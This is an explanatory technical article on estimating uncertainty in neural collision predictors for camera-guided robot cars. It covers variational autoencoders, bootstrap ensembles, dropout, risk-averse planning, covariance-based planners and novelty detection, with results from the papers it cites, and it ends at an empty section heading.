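# Uncertainty estimation for collision prediction in robot cars with variational autoencoders

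## What a robot car's collision predictor does and what can make it wrong

A robot car that steers by camera can use a neural network to predict whether it will collide with something in the next few seconds. The network learns from recordings of earlier driving, including crashes, and engineers have good reason to rely on it only in scenes that resemble those recordings. In a building with different walls, or in front of an object that appears in no recording, the network may still output a low collision probability, and engineers can't tell from that number alone whether the prediction is well founded. Uncertainty estimation methods measure how far to trust each prediction.

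Some of these methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learn to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Engineers can use a VAE to flag camera images that look unlike the training data. They can also use it to check whether the unfamiliar part of an image changes the collision forecast. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) did this for a small remote-control car in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*.

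### A small car and its forecast

The predictor in that work follows a design by Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation*. Their car is a one-tenth-scale model with a single forward-facing camera. It drives at a fixed speed, so the only decision is the steering angle. The car labels its data automatically. Its motion sensor and wheel encoder register each collision, and the car then backs up and drives on. Each stretch of driving enters the dataset with a yes-or-no collision label for each time step. A human intervenes only when the car flips over, about once every half hour.

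A collision predictor takes in what the car observes now and the commands it plans to carry out, and it outputs the probability of a crash. McAllister and colleagues write this as

p(y | x, A, w)

where the vertical bar means "given". The symbol x stands for the camera image, which in their experiments is 64 by 36 pixels in colour, or 6,912 numbers. A is the planned sequence of sixteen steering commands. The weights w are the adjustable numbers inside the network that training sets. The outcome y is 1 for a collision and 0 for none. Their network gives a separate output for each of the sixteen coming time steps, from which the car can also work out an expected time to collision.

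The forecast has to depend on A because one image is compatible with many futures. If a wall is straight ahead, the car will crash if it holds its course but not if it turns in time. The car of Kahn and colleagues uses this dependence on A to steer. It draws many random steering sequences, runs each through the predictor, picks the one with the lowest forecast risk, carries out only the first command and starts again with the next image. In their simulator the car travels at 2 metres per second and chooses an angle every quarter of a second, so a plan of sixteen commands reaches eight metres ahead. A forecast that is wrongly low does particular harm here because the car picks the plan with the lowest forecast.

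Training adjusts w to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For each recorded time step, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the car crashed, the penalty is about 0.7 for a forecast of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a forecast of 0.01. The penalty is therefore large for confident mistakes, but it applies only to images in the dataset and does not constrain the output for others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, an earlier paper by Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), concludes that a predictor trained in this way cannot give meaningful forecasts for completely novel inputs and may classify an unsafe place as safe.

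### Noise, weights and unfamiliar scenes

A collision prediction can be unreliable for largely unrelated reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Some collisions can't be predicted with certainty because of noise in the data. For example, a car may approach a door frame at an angle where a little wheel slip determines whether it clips the edge. From the same image and the same plan, it sometimes crashes and sometimes does not. The right forecast may then be a collision probability of 0.4, and more recordings will not move it to 0 or 1. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes this as noise inherent in the observations, or aleatoric uncertainty. An ordinary predictor can represent it because its output is already a probability. However, that output does not capture uncertainty about the weights that produced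 it, as *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson et al., 2019) points out.

Weight uncertainty (also model or epistemic uncertainty) comes from having too few examples. Suppose the car's recordings include only a handful of approaches to a glass door. Many different settings of w fit those few approaches equally well, and they disagree about the next one. Ordinary training picks a single setting and discards the rest. A Bayesian treatment keeps them all and averages their forecasts:

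p(y | x, A) = ∫ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) dw

Here D is the training data, and p(w | D) is how plausible each setting of the weights is given that data. The integral covers every possible setting, which can't be computed for a real network, so engineers approximate it, for instance by training several networks separately or by switching off random parts of one. The spread of the individual forecasts helps separate chance from a lack of data, which their average can't do. If all plausible settings give a collision probability of 0.5, the outcome really is close to a coin toss. If half give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the uncertainty comes from too little data, and training on more approaches to glass doors would remove it.

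The predictor can also go wrong when the car drives somewhere unlike the places where it was trained. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in cities and then used on a country road, where its outputs may be overconfident, wrong or unpredictable. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, call this distributional uncertainty, which stems from a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

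More driving in the same city reduces weight uncertainty, but not the uncertainty caused by a mismatch between the training data and new surroundings. Each new city recording rules out some settings of w that give wrong predictions on city streets, so p(w | D) narrows and the remaining settings give increasingly similar predictions there. None of the recordings shows a country road, so none of them tests the predictions for country roads. Those predictions may differ, in which case their spread gives a warning. They may also be similar only because the settings share an architecture and a training history, in which case the spread is small even though the forecast is baseless. Only data from country roads could show whether the predictions are right. Malinin and Gales recommend collecting such data once a system detects the mismatch, but a car that learns from its own collisions would have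 to crash on country roads to collect it.

Researchers disagree about whether distributional uncertainty is a separate category. In the Bayesian view, it is part of weight uncertainty. With the right prior assumptions, the plausible settings of w would agree near the training data and diverge far from it, so their spread would reflect both kinds of uncertainty. Malinin and Gales accept this as an aim but doubt that anyone can guarantee it for networks with tens of millions of parameters, where a suitable prior and approximation are hard to find. McAllister and colleagues class distributional uncertainty as a type of model uncertainty but still treat it separately. The separation is mostly practical, because a method that measures weight uncertainty well may still miss an unfamiliar scene.

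### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different properties

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the field has no generally agreed definition and that authors often leave theirs implicit. Some changes affect only how a scene looks, as when a drone's vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Others affect what a scene contains, such as a new class of object. A distribution describes a whole collection of images, but a moving car has to judge images as they arrive, so detectors tend to test whether each image would be very improbable under the training distribution. A rare but legitimate image, such as a picture of one of the few glass doors, can also fail that test.

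Suppose the car learned to drive in a corridor with white walls that are later painted green. A large share of the pixels in every image now differs from the training data, but the corridor's geometry is unchanged, so each steering plan leads where it did before. McAllister and colleagues make the same point with a robot that trained under white ceilings and moves to a building with black ones. The robot may still drive well, even though a detector of unfamiliar images would immediately flag the new images.

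Suppose instead that the walls stay white and someone leaves a stepladder in the corridor, an object that wasn't in the car's training data. Measured by the number of changed pixels, this image is much closer to the training data than the green corridor is, but any plan that runs through the ladder now ends in a crash. A score of overall unfamiliarity can therefore wrongly rank the green corridor as the more dangerous scene. The danger also depends on A, which a score computed from the image alone can't take into account. For example, a ladder on the left is no threat to a plan that turns right.

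Whether an unfamiliar feature such as the green wall matters depends on the trained network as well as the scene. Trained networks often learn accidental regularities instead of the real cause. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that could identify kitchen objects by their background and fail when a pan lies on a sofa. Similarly, if every wall in the recordings was white, a predictor may have learned to recognize walls by their whiteness, and green paint would then badly disrupt its predictions.

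In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore propose judging a safety check by its ability to discard incorrect predictions. They call an input on which the model fails "out of model scope". In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also distinguish out-of-scope inputs from OOD inputs, because a model may generalise to some OOD inputs and fail on some that resemble its training data. For example, the green corridor may be OOD but within the model's scope, while the glass door may be in-distribution but out of scope.

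### How a variational autoencoder models images

Measuring how unfamiliar an image is requires a model of what familiar images look like. The VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, is one such model. It learns from images without collision labels and works in four steps.

1. The encoder, a neural network, takes an image x and outputs a mean and a spread for each of a small number of latent variables. Together these define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution q(z | x). The car's VAE in the work of McAllister and colleagues has 32 latent variables, so 6,912 pixel values shrink to 32 means and 32 spreads.
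2. The latent variable z is the short vector of numbers that summarises the image. Nobody assigns a meaning to its entries. Training may lead some of them to track the position of a wall or the brightness of the floor.
3. The VAE draws a random value of z from q(z | x) by taking the mean and adding random noise in proportion to the spread. Because the noise comes from a fixed outside source, training can still trace how a change in the encoder's weights would alter the result. Two draws for the same image give slightly different values of z.
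4. The decoder, a second network, maps z to a probability distribution over images, p(x | z). For each pixel it may give, say, a probability for every one of 256 brightness levels. The image it produces is the reconstruction.

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the training images:

L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | x). The reconstruction term, E[log p(x | z)], is higher when the decoder can better recover the original pixels from z. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Here it compares the encoder's output for one image with the prior p(z), a standard bell curve that is the same for all images. The formula subtracts this divergence,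 which favors an encoder whose output stays close to the prior.

With the reconstruction term alone, the encoder could give every image its own narrow distribution, far from all the others, and a z that fell between them would decode to nonsense. The Kullback-Leibler term counters this, but on its own it would give every image the same distribution, and z would carry no information. With both terms, the encoder keeps a detail in z if it improves the reconstruction score by more than it increases the penalty for distance from the prior. Neither term depends on y, so a detail can be lost even if it matters for predicting a collision. For example, a thin table leg covers few pixels and contributes little to the reconstruction score, even when the car is about to hit it.

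### The likelihood of an image and the scores built on it

The likelihood of an image, p(x), is the probability density that a generative model assigns to it. For a VAE it is an average over all values of z that the prior allows:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

In words, try every possible z, ask how probable the decoder makes this exact image, and weight the answers by the prior. The integral has no exact solution and no efficient direct estimate. The encoder offers a way round, because it points to the values of z that plausibly belong to the image. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the relation between what the VAE can compute and what one would like to know:

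log p(x) = L(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The divergence on the right compares the encoder's distribution with p(z | x), the exact distribution over z that the decoder and the prior imply for this image. (The divergence inside L(x) compares the encoder's distribution with the prior.) Nobody can compute p(z | x), but the divergence on the right cannot be negative, so the training objective L(x) is a lower bound on the log-likelihood log p(x). The gap between them is the encoder's error. Raising L(x) tends to both improve the model of the images and shrink that error.

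The gap can differ from one image to the next. An unfamiliar image is outside the encoder's training data, so a low L(x) may reflect a poor encoding as well as an improbable image. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) use a tighter lower bound, which draws several values of z for the same image and weights them by how well each one accounts for it.

Most detectors report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(x), which is higher for less probable images. A VAE gives a lower bound on the likelihood, so its NLL can be higher than the true value. Dividing the NLL by the number of pixel values makes it comparable across image sizes. The simplest VAE detector flags an image as OOD when its NLL exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that a model fitted to the training images should assign low likelihood to other kinds of images.

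Lowering the threshold of such a detector catches more positive cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank cases backwards. An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as positive. A detector could reach 1 at picking out images from a repainted building and still do no better than guessing at picking out crashes.

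A robot car is a cyber-physical system (CPS), a system in which software senses and controls a physical process. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes such a system as a loop in which a perception component interprets the surroundings, a controller acts on the machine, the machine's state changes, and perception starts again. A runtime monitor checks whether the system's learned components are still reliable while the system operates. In a robot car, the monitor's alarm can trigger an intervention, in which the car stops or hands control to a human.

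## Measuring the collision predictor's uncertainty about its own weights

Engineers approximate the average over all plausible weights w with a sample of several settings that all fit the recordings. They run the same image and plan through the predictor with each setting and take the standard deviation of the outputs as a measure of weight uncertainty. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the sample, which affects how much computation they need and how much uncertainty they miss.

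### Training several networks

A bootstrap ensemble gets its sample by training several networks, each on a different dataset and from different random starting weights. To make each dataset from, say, 10,000 recorded stretches of driving, engineers draw 10,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some stretches turn up several times, and about 37 percent don't turn up at all. If the car approached a glass door only once, roughly a third of the networks train without that approach, so their forecasts for glass doors are likely to differ from the others'. If it approached brick walls hundreds of times, every network trains on many of those approaches, and the forecasts for brick walls agree.

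The method works with any kind of network, but each member adds a full training run, a set of weights to store and a calculation for every plan the car considers. In their paper on uncertainty-aware collision avoidance, Kahn and colleagues note that robots usually have time for only a few networks, which often makes the uncertainty estimate inaccurate. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a standard deviation from five networks is typically off by about a third, and one from fifty by about a tenth. With only five networks, the predictions may happen to be similar for a plan on which fifty would disagree.

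Adding networks doesn't remove every source of error. Resampling imitates recording other drives in the same places, so it measures how much the forecast depends on which drives happened to be recorded. The resampled data contain no drives from a different building.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes ensembles as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty and tests them on tasks as large as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It recommends training each network with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest when the forecast probability equals the true frequency. The cross-entropy penalty for collision predictors is one such rule. The same approach extends to ensembles of world models, which predict how a whole scene will develop.

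### Sampling from a single network

Dropout requires much less training because it needs only one network. Engineers first used it against overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training data too closely. At each training step, dropout randomly sets each of the network's units to zero with probability p. Engineers normally switch it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, which gives a reason to leave it on. The car then runs the same image and plan through the network perhaps twenty times, each time with different units missing, and measures the spread of the outputs. Each pattern of missing units, or mask, acts as a different network.

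These networks all use subsets of the same weights, so they tend to resemble each other more than separately trained networks do. Their spread also depends on p, which an engineer chooses. A unit that contributes an amount a to the output adds a²p(1 − p) to the output's variance. Kahn and colleagues used p = 0.2 in simulation and p = 0.05 on real robots. With the same weights and no new data, the lower value gives about half the standard deviation.

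Engineers could find a good p by training networks with many different values and comparing them, but testing every combination of five values across four layers would take 625 training runs. The right value also changes as a robot collects data, because more data should reduce the uncertainty about the weights. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) therefore lets the network learn a separate p for each layer during ordinary training. Standard dropout either keeps or removes each unit, and training can't track the effect of a small change in p through an all-or-nothing choice. Concrete dropout replaces that choice with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1 and changes smoothly with p.

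The training objective must also give p a reason to be larger than zero, since a network usually fits its data best with all its units in place. Gal and colleagues add a term that grows with the entropy of the masks,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. Its influence on the objective is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. With little data, the term pulls p towards 0.5 and the forecasts spread widely. With more data, the fit to the examples dominates and p falls. In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates started near 0.5 with 10 points and reached 0.2 to 0.4 with 10,000, while the measured weight uncertainty decreased. Gal and colleagues measured that uncertainty on new points from the same distribution as the training data, so the test doesn't establish how large the spread would be elsewhere.

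Instead of removing units, *Bayes by Backprop* varies every weight. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give each weight a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. To draw a network from these curves, the method takes a random number ε for each weight and computes w = μ + σε, the same device with which a VAE draws a latent variable. Training minimises

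KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E[log p(D | w)]

where q(w) is the learned distribution over weights, p(w) is a prior and D is the training data. The objective balances closeness to the prior against the ability to predict the recordings, much as a VAE's objective does for images. The method doubles the number of parameters to train. Afterwards it can supply as many networks as the car has time to run.

Bayes by Backprop can still understate uncertainty because Blundell and colleagues treat the weights as independent. Suppose two weights can take many values as long as their sum stays the same. The plausible pairs then lie along a narrow diagonal ridge. Two independent bell curves can't follow a diagonal, so curves wide enough to span the ridge would also cover many pairs that fit the data badly. Training penalises covering those pairs much more than leaving out pairs that fit well, so the curves shrink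 until they cover a small part of the ridge. Dropout is a variational approximation of the same type, and Kahn and colleagues give this as the reason it underestimates uncertainty.

### From a spread of scores to a cautious plan

Kahn and colleagues combined bootstrapping with dropout to control a drone and a small car. These robots choose their speed as well as their direction, unlike the fixed-speed car the group built later. The predictor takes a small greyscale camera image, 16 by 16 pixels for the drone and 32 by 18 for the car, and a planned sequence of commands. It outputs a single probability that the robot will collide at some point during the plan. The network is small, with two layers of 40 units each.

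Its last step turns a score f, which can be any number, into a probability with the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and strongly negative scores become probabilities close to 0. Each combination of an ensemble member and a dropout mask gives its own score for the same image and plan. Kahn and colleagues calculate the mean E[f] and the standard deviation sd[f] of these scores and define a risk-averse estimate:

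risk = L(E[f] + λ·sd[f])

The number λ sets how cautious the robot should be. If the mean score is −3 and the standard deviation is 2, the estimated risk is L(−3) = 0.05 with λ = 0, L(−1) = 0.27 with λ = 1, and L(1) = 0.73 with λ = 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, averaging the networks' probabilities gives about 0.13. A large λ deliberately puts the estimate above that average, so 0.73 is not a prediction that the robot would crash in 73 of 100 such situations. With λ = 0, the estimate falls below the average because it ignores the spread of the scores.

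Kahn and colleagues add the standard deviation before applying the logistic function because the function flattens out near 0 and 1, which shrinks differences between the networks' outputs there. Suppose two networks give a plan scores of −9 and −3. The probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.047, with a mean and standard deviation of about 0.024 each. Adding two standard deviations to the mean gives a risk of only 0.07. The scores themselves have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 3, so with λ = 2 the risk-averse estimate is L(0) = 0.5.

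The robot chooses a plan by comparing total costs. One part of the cost measures how far the plan falls short of the task, such as driving at the desired speed. The other part, the collision cost, is the risk-averse estimate multiplied by the square of the robot's speed and a fixed weighting factor. If the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.73, the collision cost rises about fifteenfold, and the robot would have to slow to roughly a quarter of its speed to bring that cost back down. The robot therefore tends to move slowly when its networks disagree, so the collisions it needs to learn from happen at low speed. As it retrains on them, its predictions become more certain and it speeds up.

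### Tests on drones and a car

In simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) learned to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylinder with a radius of 0.2 metres. Kahn and colleagues used 50 bootstrapped networks and trained the drone for 20 rounds of 20 flights each, repeating every experiment five times. With λ = 0, the drone came close to the desired speed but collided at high speed during training. Positive values of λ led to slower collisions. When λ was too large, the drone learned more slowly and never reached the best performance.

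Kahn and colleagues tested whether any penalty on risk would have made the drone fly slowly and crash gently by replacing the uncertainty term, based on the standard deviation, with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 didn't improve safety and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but severely reduced its performance. Adding a number that large to the score would push the estimated risk to practically 1 for every plan, whatever the camera showed. Raising the weight of collisions in the cost function, without an uncertainty term, didn't make training safer either. These controls show that the benefit came from a penalty that varied with the scene and the plan, rather than from a uniform preference for slow flight. They don't establish how closely the standard deviation tracked the predictor's actual errors.

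On real hardware, the need to respond in real time limited the ensemble to five networks. A Parrot Bebop 2 drone learned to fly around a single obstacle at up to 1.6 metres per second, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. In five runs per setting, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at higher speeds. However, it took longer to approach the target speed and still fell short at the end. Kahn and colleagues suggest that overly pessimistic uncertainty estimates may be one reason. The pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and the algorithm counted each intervention as a collision, so the results partly reflect the pilot's judgement.

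The car could crash at full speed, and switches on its front recorded each impact. In each run, it had about 15 minutes of driving to learn to travel at 1.2 metres per second between walls and an obstacle. With λ = 1, it had 13 percent fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 metres per second than with λ = 0. The two versions drove at similar speeds, and by the end of training both avoided collisions in almost 70 percent of drives. Kahn and colleagues ran each setting only twice, so the difference in crashes could easily be due to chance.

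All three experiments support using weight uncertainty while a robot still has little data. But the robots trained and drove in the same surroundings throughout, so the results don't show how the estimates would behave in a new building.

### When every network makes the same mistake

The networks in an ensemble make different predictions only if something in their training caused them to differ. All five networks can learn to recognise walls by their whiteness, because this shortcut works in every resampled dataset. In the green corridor, all five may then predict that the way ahead is clear, so the standard deviation stays small. Dropout masks have the same weakness if no part of the network responds to green walls.

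Disagreement between the scores can also be too small to change the robot's decision. If the mean score is −8 and the standard deviation is 2, the risk-averse estimate with λ = 2 is L(−4), or about 0.02, so the robot would proceed. The standard deviation is the same as in the example with a mean of −3, where the estimate was 0.73. Training a network to output its own variance doesn't solve this problem. As Kahn and colleagues explain, such a network learns the noise in its training data and may output low variance for images unlike any it was trained on.

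Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, tested how an ensemble responds to inputs altered in ways that never occurred in training. In their simulation, a vehicle learned to avoid a moving obstacle from measurements of its position and velocity. Five networks, each run with twenty dropout masks, produced 100 forecasts in total in 32 milliseconds. The variance of the forecasts, summed over the possible actions, averaged 0.36 on familiar inputs. It rose to 0.82 with added noise, 1.37 with the velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing and 2.41 with the position hidden. The vehicle collided less often on the altered inputs than one that ignored uncertainty, except with missing observations, where the two did about equally well.

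The variance did not rise significantly when the vehicle met obstacles that made no effort to avoid it, although it had trained only with cooperative ones. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the new behaviour may have resembled the training data, since cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines while they are far away, or that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty. They also calculated the variance from the probabilities instead of the scores, which could have hidden some disagreement. The variance gave a clear warning of noisy measurements but not of this change in behaviour, which matters greatly for safety. McAllister and colleagues later combined estimators of this kind with a VAE to deal with unfamiliar images.

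### Planners that receive explicit covariances

Some recent work on collision risk measures a different uncertainty. It assumes that a perception system has already detected the other road users, and it estimates how accurate their measured positions and predicted movements are. It expresses this uncertainty as a covariance, a small table of numbers that describes how large the likely errors are in each direction and how they are correlated. On a map, a covariance appears as an ellipse around the estimated position. The planner receives these ellipses directly and can use them to calculate a collision probability.

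Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, do this for a vehicle that has to cross an intersection. Their system tracks another vehicle with a separate model for each manoeuvre, such as going straight or turning left, and assigns each a probability according to how well it fits the observed movement. It then forecasts a path for each manoeuvre, with a covariance at every step. To this it adds the covariance of the first vehicle's own position and takes the standard deviation σ along the line between the two vehicles. If d is the expected gap at their closest approach, the collision probability is

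1 − Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(v) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below v. For an expected gap of one metre, the probability is about 0.00003 if σ is 0.25 metres, 0.02 if it is 0.5 metres and 0.16 if it is one metre. When the probability for the most likely manoeuvre exceeds 0.01, the system closes off the part of the lane that the other vehicle would cross, and the planner looks for a path in the remaining space.

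In 100 simulated trials, this system had no collisions, while a planner that treated its forecasts as certain collided in 36. A chance-constrained planner, which accepts only plans that keep the collision probability below a limit, collided in 10 and reached its goal in 58. As uncertainty grew, the clearance it required could exceed the width of the lane, and it found no permissible plan in 14 percent of planning cycles. Xu and colleagues also removed parts of their system. Collisions rose to 5 percent when the system underestimated localisation errors, to 9 percent when it assumed that the other vehicle would keep a constant velocity, and to 29 percent when it picked the manoeuvre at random and treated its choice as certain. Small wheeled robots then completed four test scenarios without a collision, including one in which the other robot zigzagged in a way that none of the models described.

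Zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent. The safety guarantee also depends on errors following bell curves with the stated covariances.

A collision probability doesn't measure how bad the collision would be. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define risk as expected severity, the harm from each possible collision weighted by its probability. Their severity measure depends on which parts of the vehicles meet and on kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, like the collision cost of Kahn and colleagues. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles to speed up the calculation. One estimate takes 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 milliseconds with three, which is fast enough for planning while driving. They assume that the car knows its own position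 and speed exactly, and they haven't yet tested the estimate in a planner.

### Wrong covariances and their effect on driving

Collision probabilities are calibrated if they match what happens. Among all the moments when the forecast is 5 percent, a collision should follow about 5 percent of the time. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, examined what a planner does when its probabilities rest on wrong covariances. They simulated a robot driving down a corridor among pedestrians and deliberately made the covariances too small or too large, separately for the pedestrians' predicted positions and for the robot's own position. A collision meant that the robot came within 0.8 metres of a person. In the most crowded scenario, the results were as follows:

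| Pedestrian covariances | Robot covariances | Mean predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| too small | too small | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% | 0.80 m/s |
| too small | too large | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% | 0.80 m/s |
| too large | too small | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% | 0.72 m/s |
| too large | too large | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% | 0.80 m/s |

Serfling and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the cross-entropy penalty for the same forecasts. If a collision occurs, log loss adds 3.0 for a forecast of 0.05 and 7.8 for a forecast of 0.0004, while the Brier score is nearly the same in both cases. In the crowded scenario, log loss was above 1.0 when the pedestrian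 covariances were too small and 0.13 to 0.20 when they were larger.

Large covariances for the pedestrians made the robot slow and cautious. When the robot's own covariance was also large, the robot sped up, its predicted risk halved and its success rate fell from 95 to 67 percent. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which very uncertain position estimates can lower the calculated risk of a collision. Suppose that a pedestrian's estimated position is one metre away along a line and that a collision means being within 0.8 metres. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the collision probability is 0.02. It rises to 0.39 with a standard deviation of one metre, but falls to 0.06 with a standard deviation of ten metres, because most of the bell curve then lies far away on either side.

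All four settings predicted far fewer collisions than occurred, even those that exaggerated the uncertainty about people's positions. In the least crowded scenario, the robot reached its goal in at least 98 percent of runs under every setting, so the harm from wrong covariances depends heavily on crowding.

It is less clear how dilution changed the robot's behaviour. The paper states a limit of 1 − 0.95, or 5 percent, on collision probability, but its rule rejects plans only above 95 percent. If the planner used 95 percent, the limit probably had little effect, and the lower predicted risk affected behaviour mainly through the penalty in the planner's objective function.

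The formula of Xu and colleagues avoids dilution because it counts every position beyond the expected gap as a collision, so a larger σ always raises the risk, up to a maximum of 0.5. The risk-averse estimate of Kahn and colleagues also rises with the standard deviation. Neither property ensures calibration, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their robots could fail catastrophically if the uncertainty estimates were too optimistic. A covariance also exists only for an object the perception system has detected. If the system overlooks an unfamiliar stepladder, the planner receives no ellipse for it and treats that part of the corridor as empty.

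## Using a variational autoencoder to flag unfamiliar images

An ensemble flags an unfamiliar scene only if its networks disagree about it. An autoencoder can check whether the camera image is unfamiliar without using the collision prediction. In the simplest design, engineers train the autoencoder on the same images as the collision predictor and measure how poorly it fits each new image. If the fit is worse than a set threshold, the car switches to a slower but safer way of driving.

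### From a reconstruction to an alarm

An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, like a VAE, but its encoder outputs a single value of z instead of a distribution. Training reduces the difference between each image x and its reconstruction x̂, usually the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/K) Σ (x_k − x̂_k)²

Here K is the number of pixel values. Because z is so short, the network has to learn regularities of the training images, such as the straight line where a corridor wall meets the floor, and use them to reconstruct each image. If an image doesn't fit these regularities, its reconstruction should be poor and its error high.

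Engineers can flag unfamiliar images using a VAE's reconstruction error or its NLL, which are closely related. If the decoder gives every pixel a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation s, the reconstruction term of the VAE's objective is minus the summed squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. The NLL also includes the Kullback-Leibler term, so it rises when an image has an unusual z, even if the reconstruction is good.

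Either score needs a threshold. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes an early proposal to derive it from the largest reconstruction error of any training image. One badly blurred recording could then raise the threshold for every later image, so most engineers use a high percentile of the training errors instead. With the 99th percentile, 1 percent of the training images exceed the threshold. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 images per second would produce a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average, although the alarms tend to come in clusters because consecutive images look alike.

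The choice of percentile depends on the consequences of an alarm. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024), which applies autoencoders to data from the Mars rover Curiosity, uses the 99.9th percentile to limit how many samples people must examine. Runtime monitors can also use conformal methods to calibrate such scores so that they correspond to false-alarm rates.

A threshold set at a percentile of the training errors can also be too low. An autoencoder often reconstructs the images it trained on better than new images of the same corridor, so more than 1 percent of the new images may have errors above the threshold. Engineers can avoid this by computing the percentile from familiar images they kept out of training.

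### Falling back on a safe planner

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, paired an autoencoder with a collision predictor on a robot that navigates by camera. They doubt that ensembles and dropout can efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates for very unfamiliar inputs. Their robot therefore uses its collision predictor only when the autoencoder classifies the camera image as familiar, and otherwise reverts to a safe prior behaviour.

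*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes Richter and Roy's design in more detail. The robot was a model race car that learned to drive through a hallway. Richter and Roy trained a single autoencoder on the car's training images with the mean squared error and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. They also trained an autoencoder only on handwritten digits, and it identified images of letters as novel.

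The robot drove 50 percent faster than its safe baseline in familiar surroundings and reverted to the baseline's behaviour in novel ones. The speed gain comes from the collision predictor, so it doesn't measure how accurately the autoencoder detects novelty, but it does show how much false alarms slow the robot. If the robot could switch instantly between the two behaviours and false alarms took up 5 percent of its driving time, its average speed would fall from 1.5 to 1.475 times the baseline speed. A missed alarm could cause a crash, so a cautious threshold makes sense for a small robot with a good fallback. False alarms are much more harmful on a busy road, where sudden braking is itself dangerous.

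The fallback also lets the robot learn about new places without crashing in them. *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter's doctoral thesis (2017), pairs the collision predictor and the novelty detector with a technique that labels the training data automatically. A robot can then start with no training. Every image is novel at first, so the robot drives in its safe mode and collects labelled images. After retraining on these, it treats that type of environment as familiar and drives faster there. This works only if the detector and the predictor learn at a similar pace. An autoencoder may reconstruct a new corridor well after a few minutes of driving, while the collision predictor still has too few examples to be reliable there.

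### Night driving and a faulty camera

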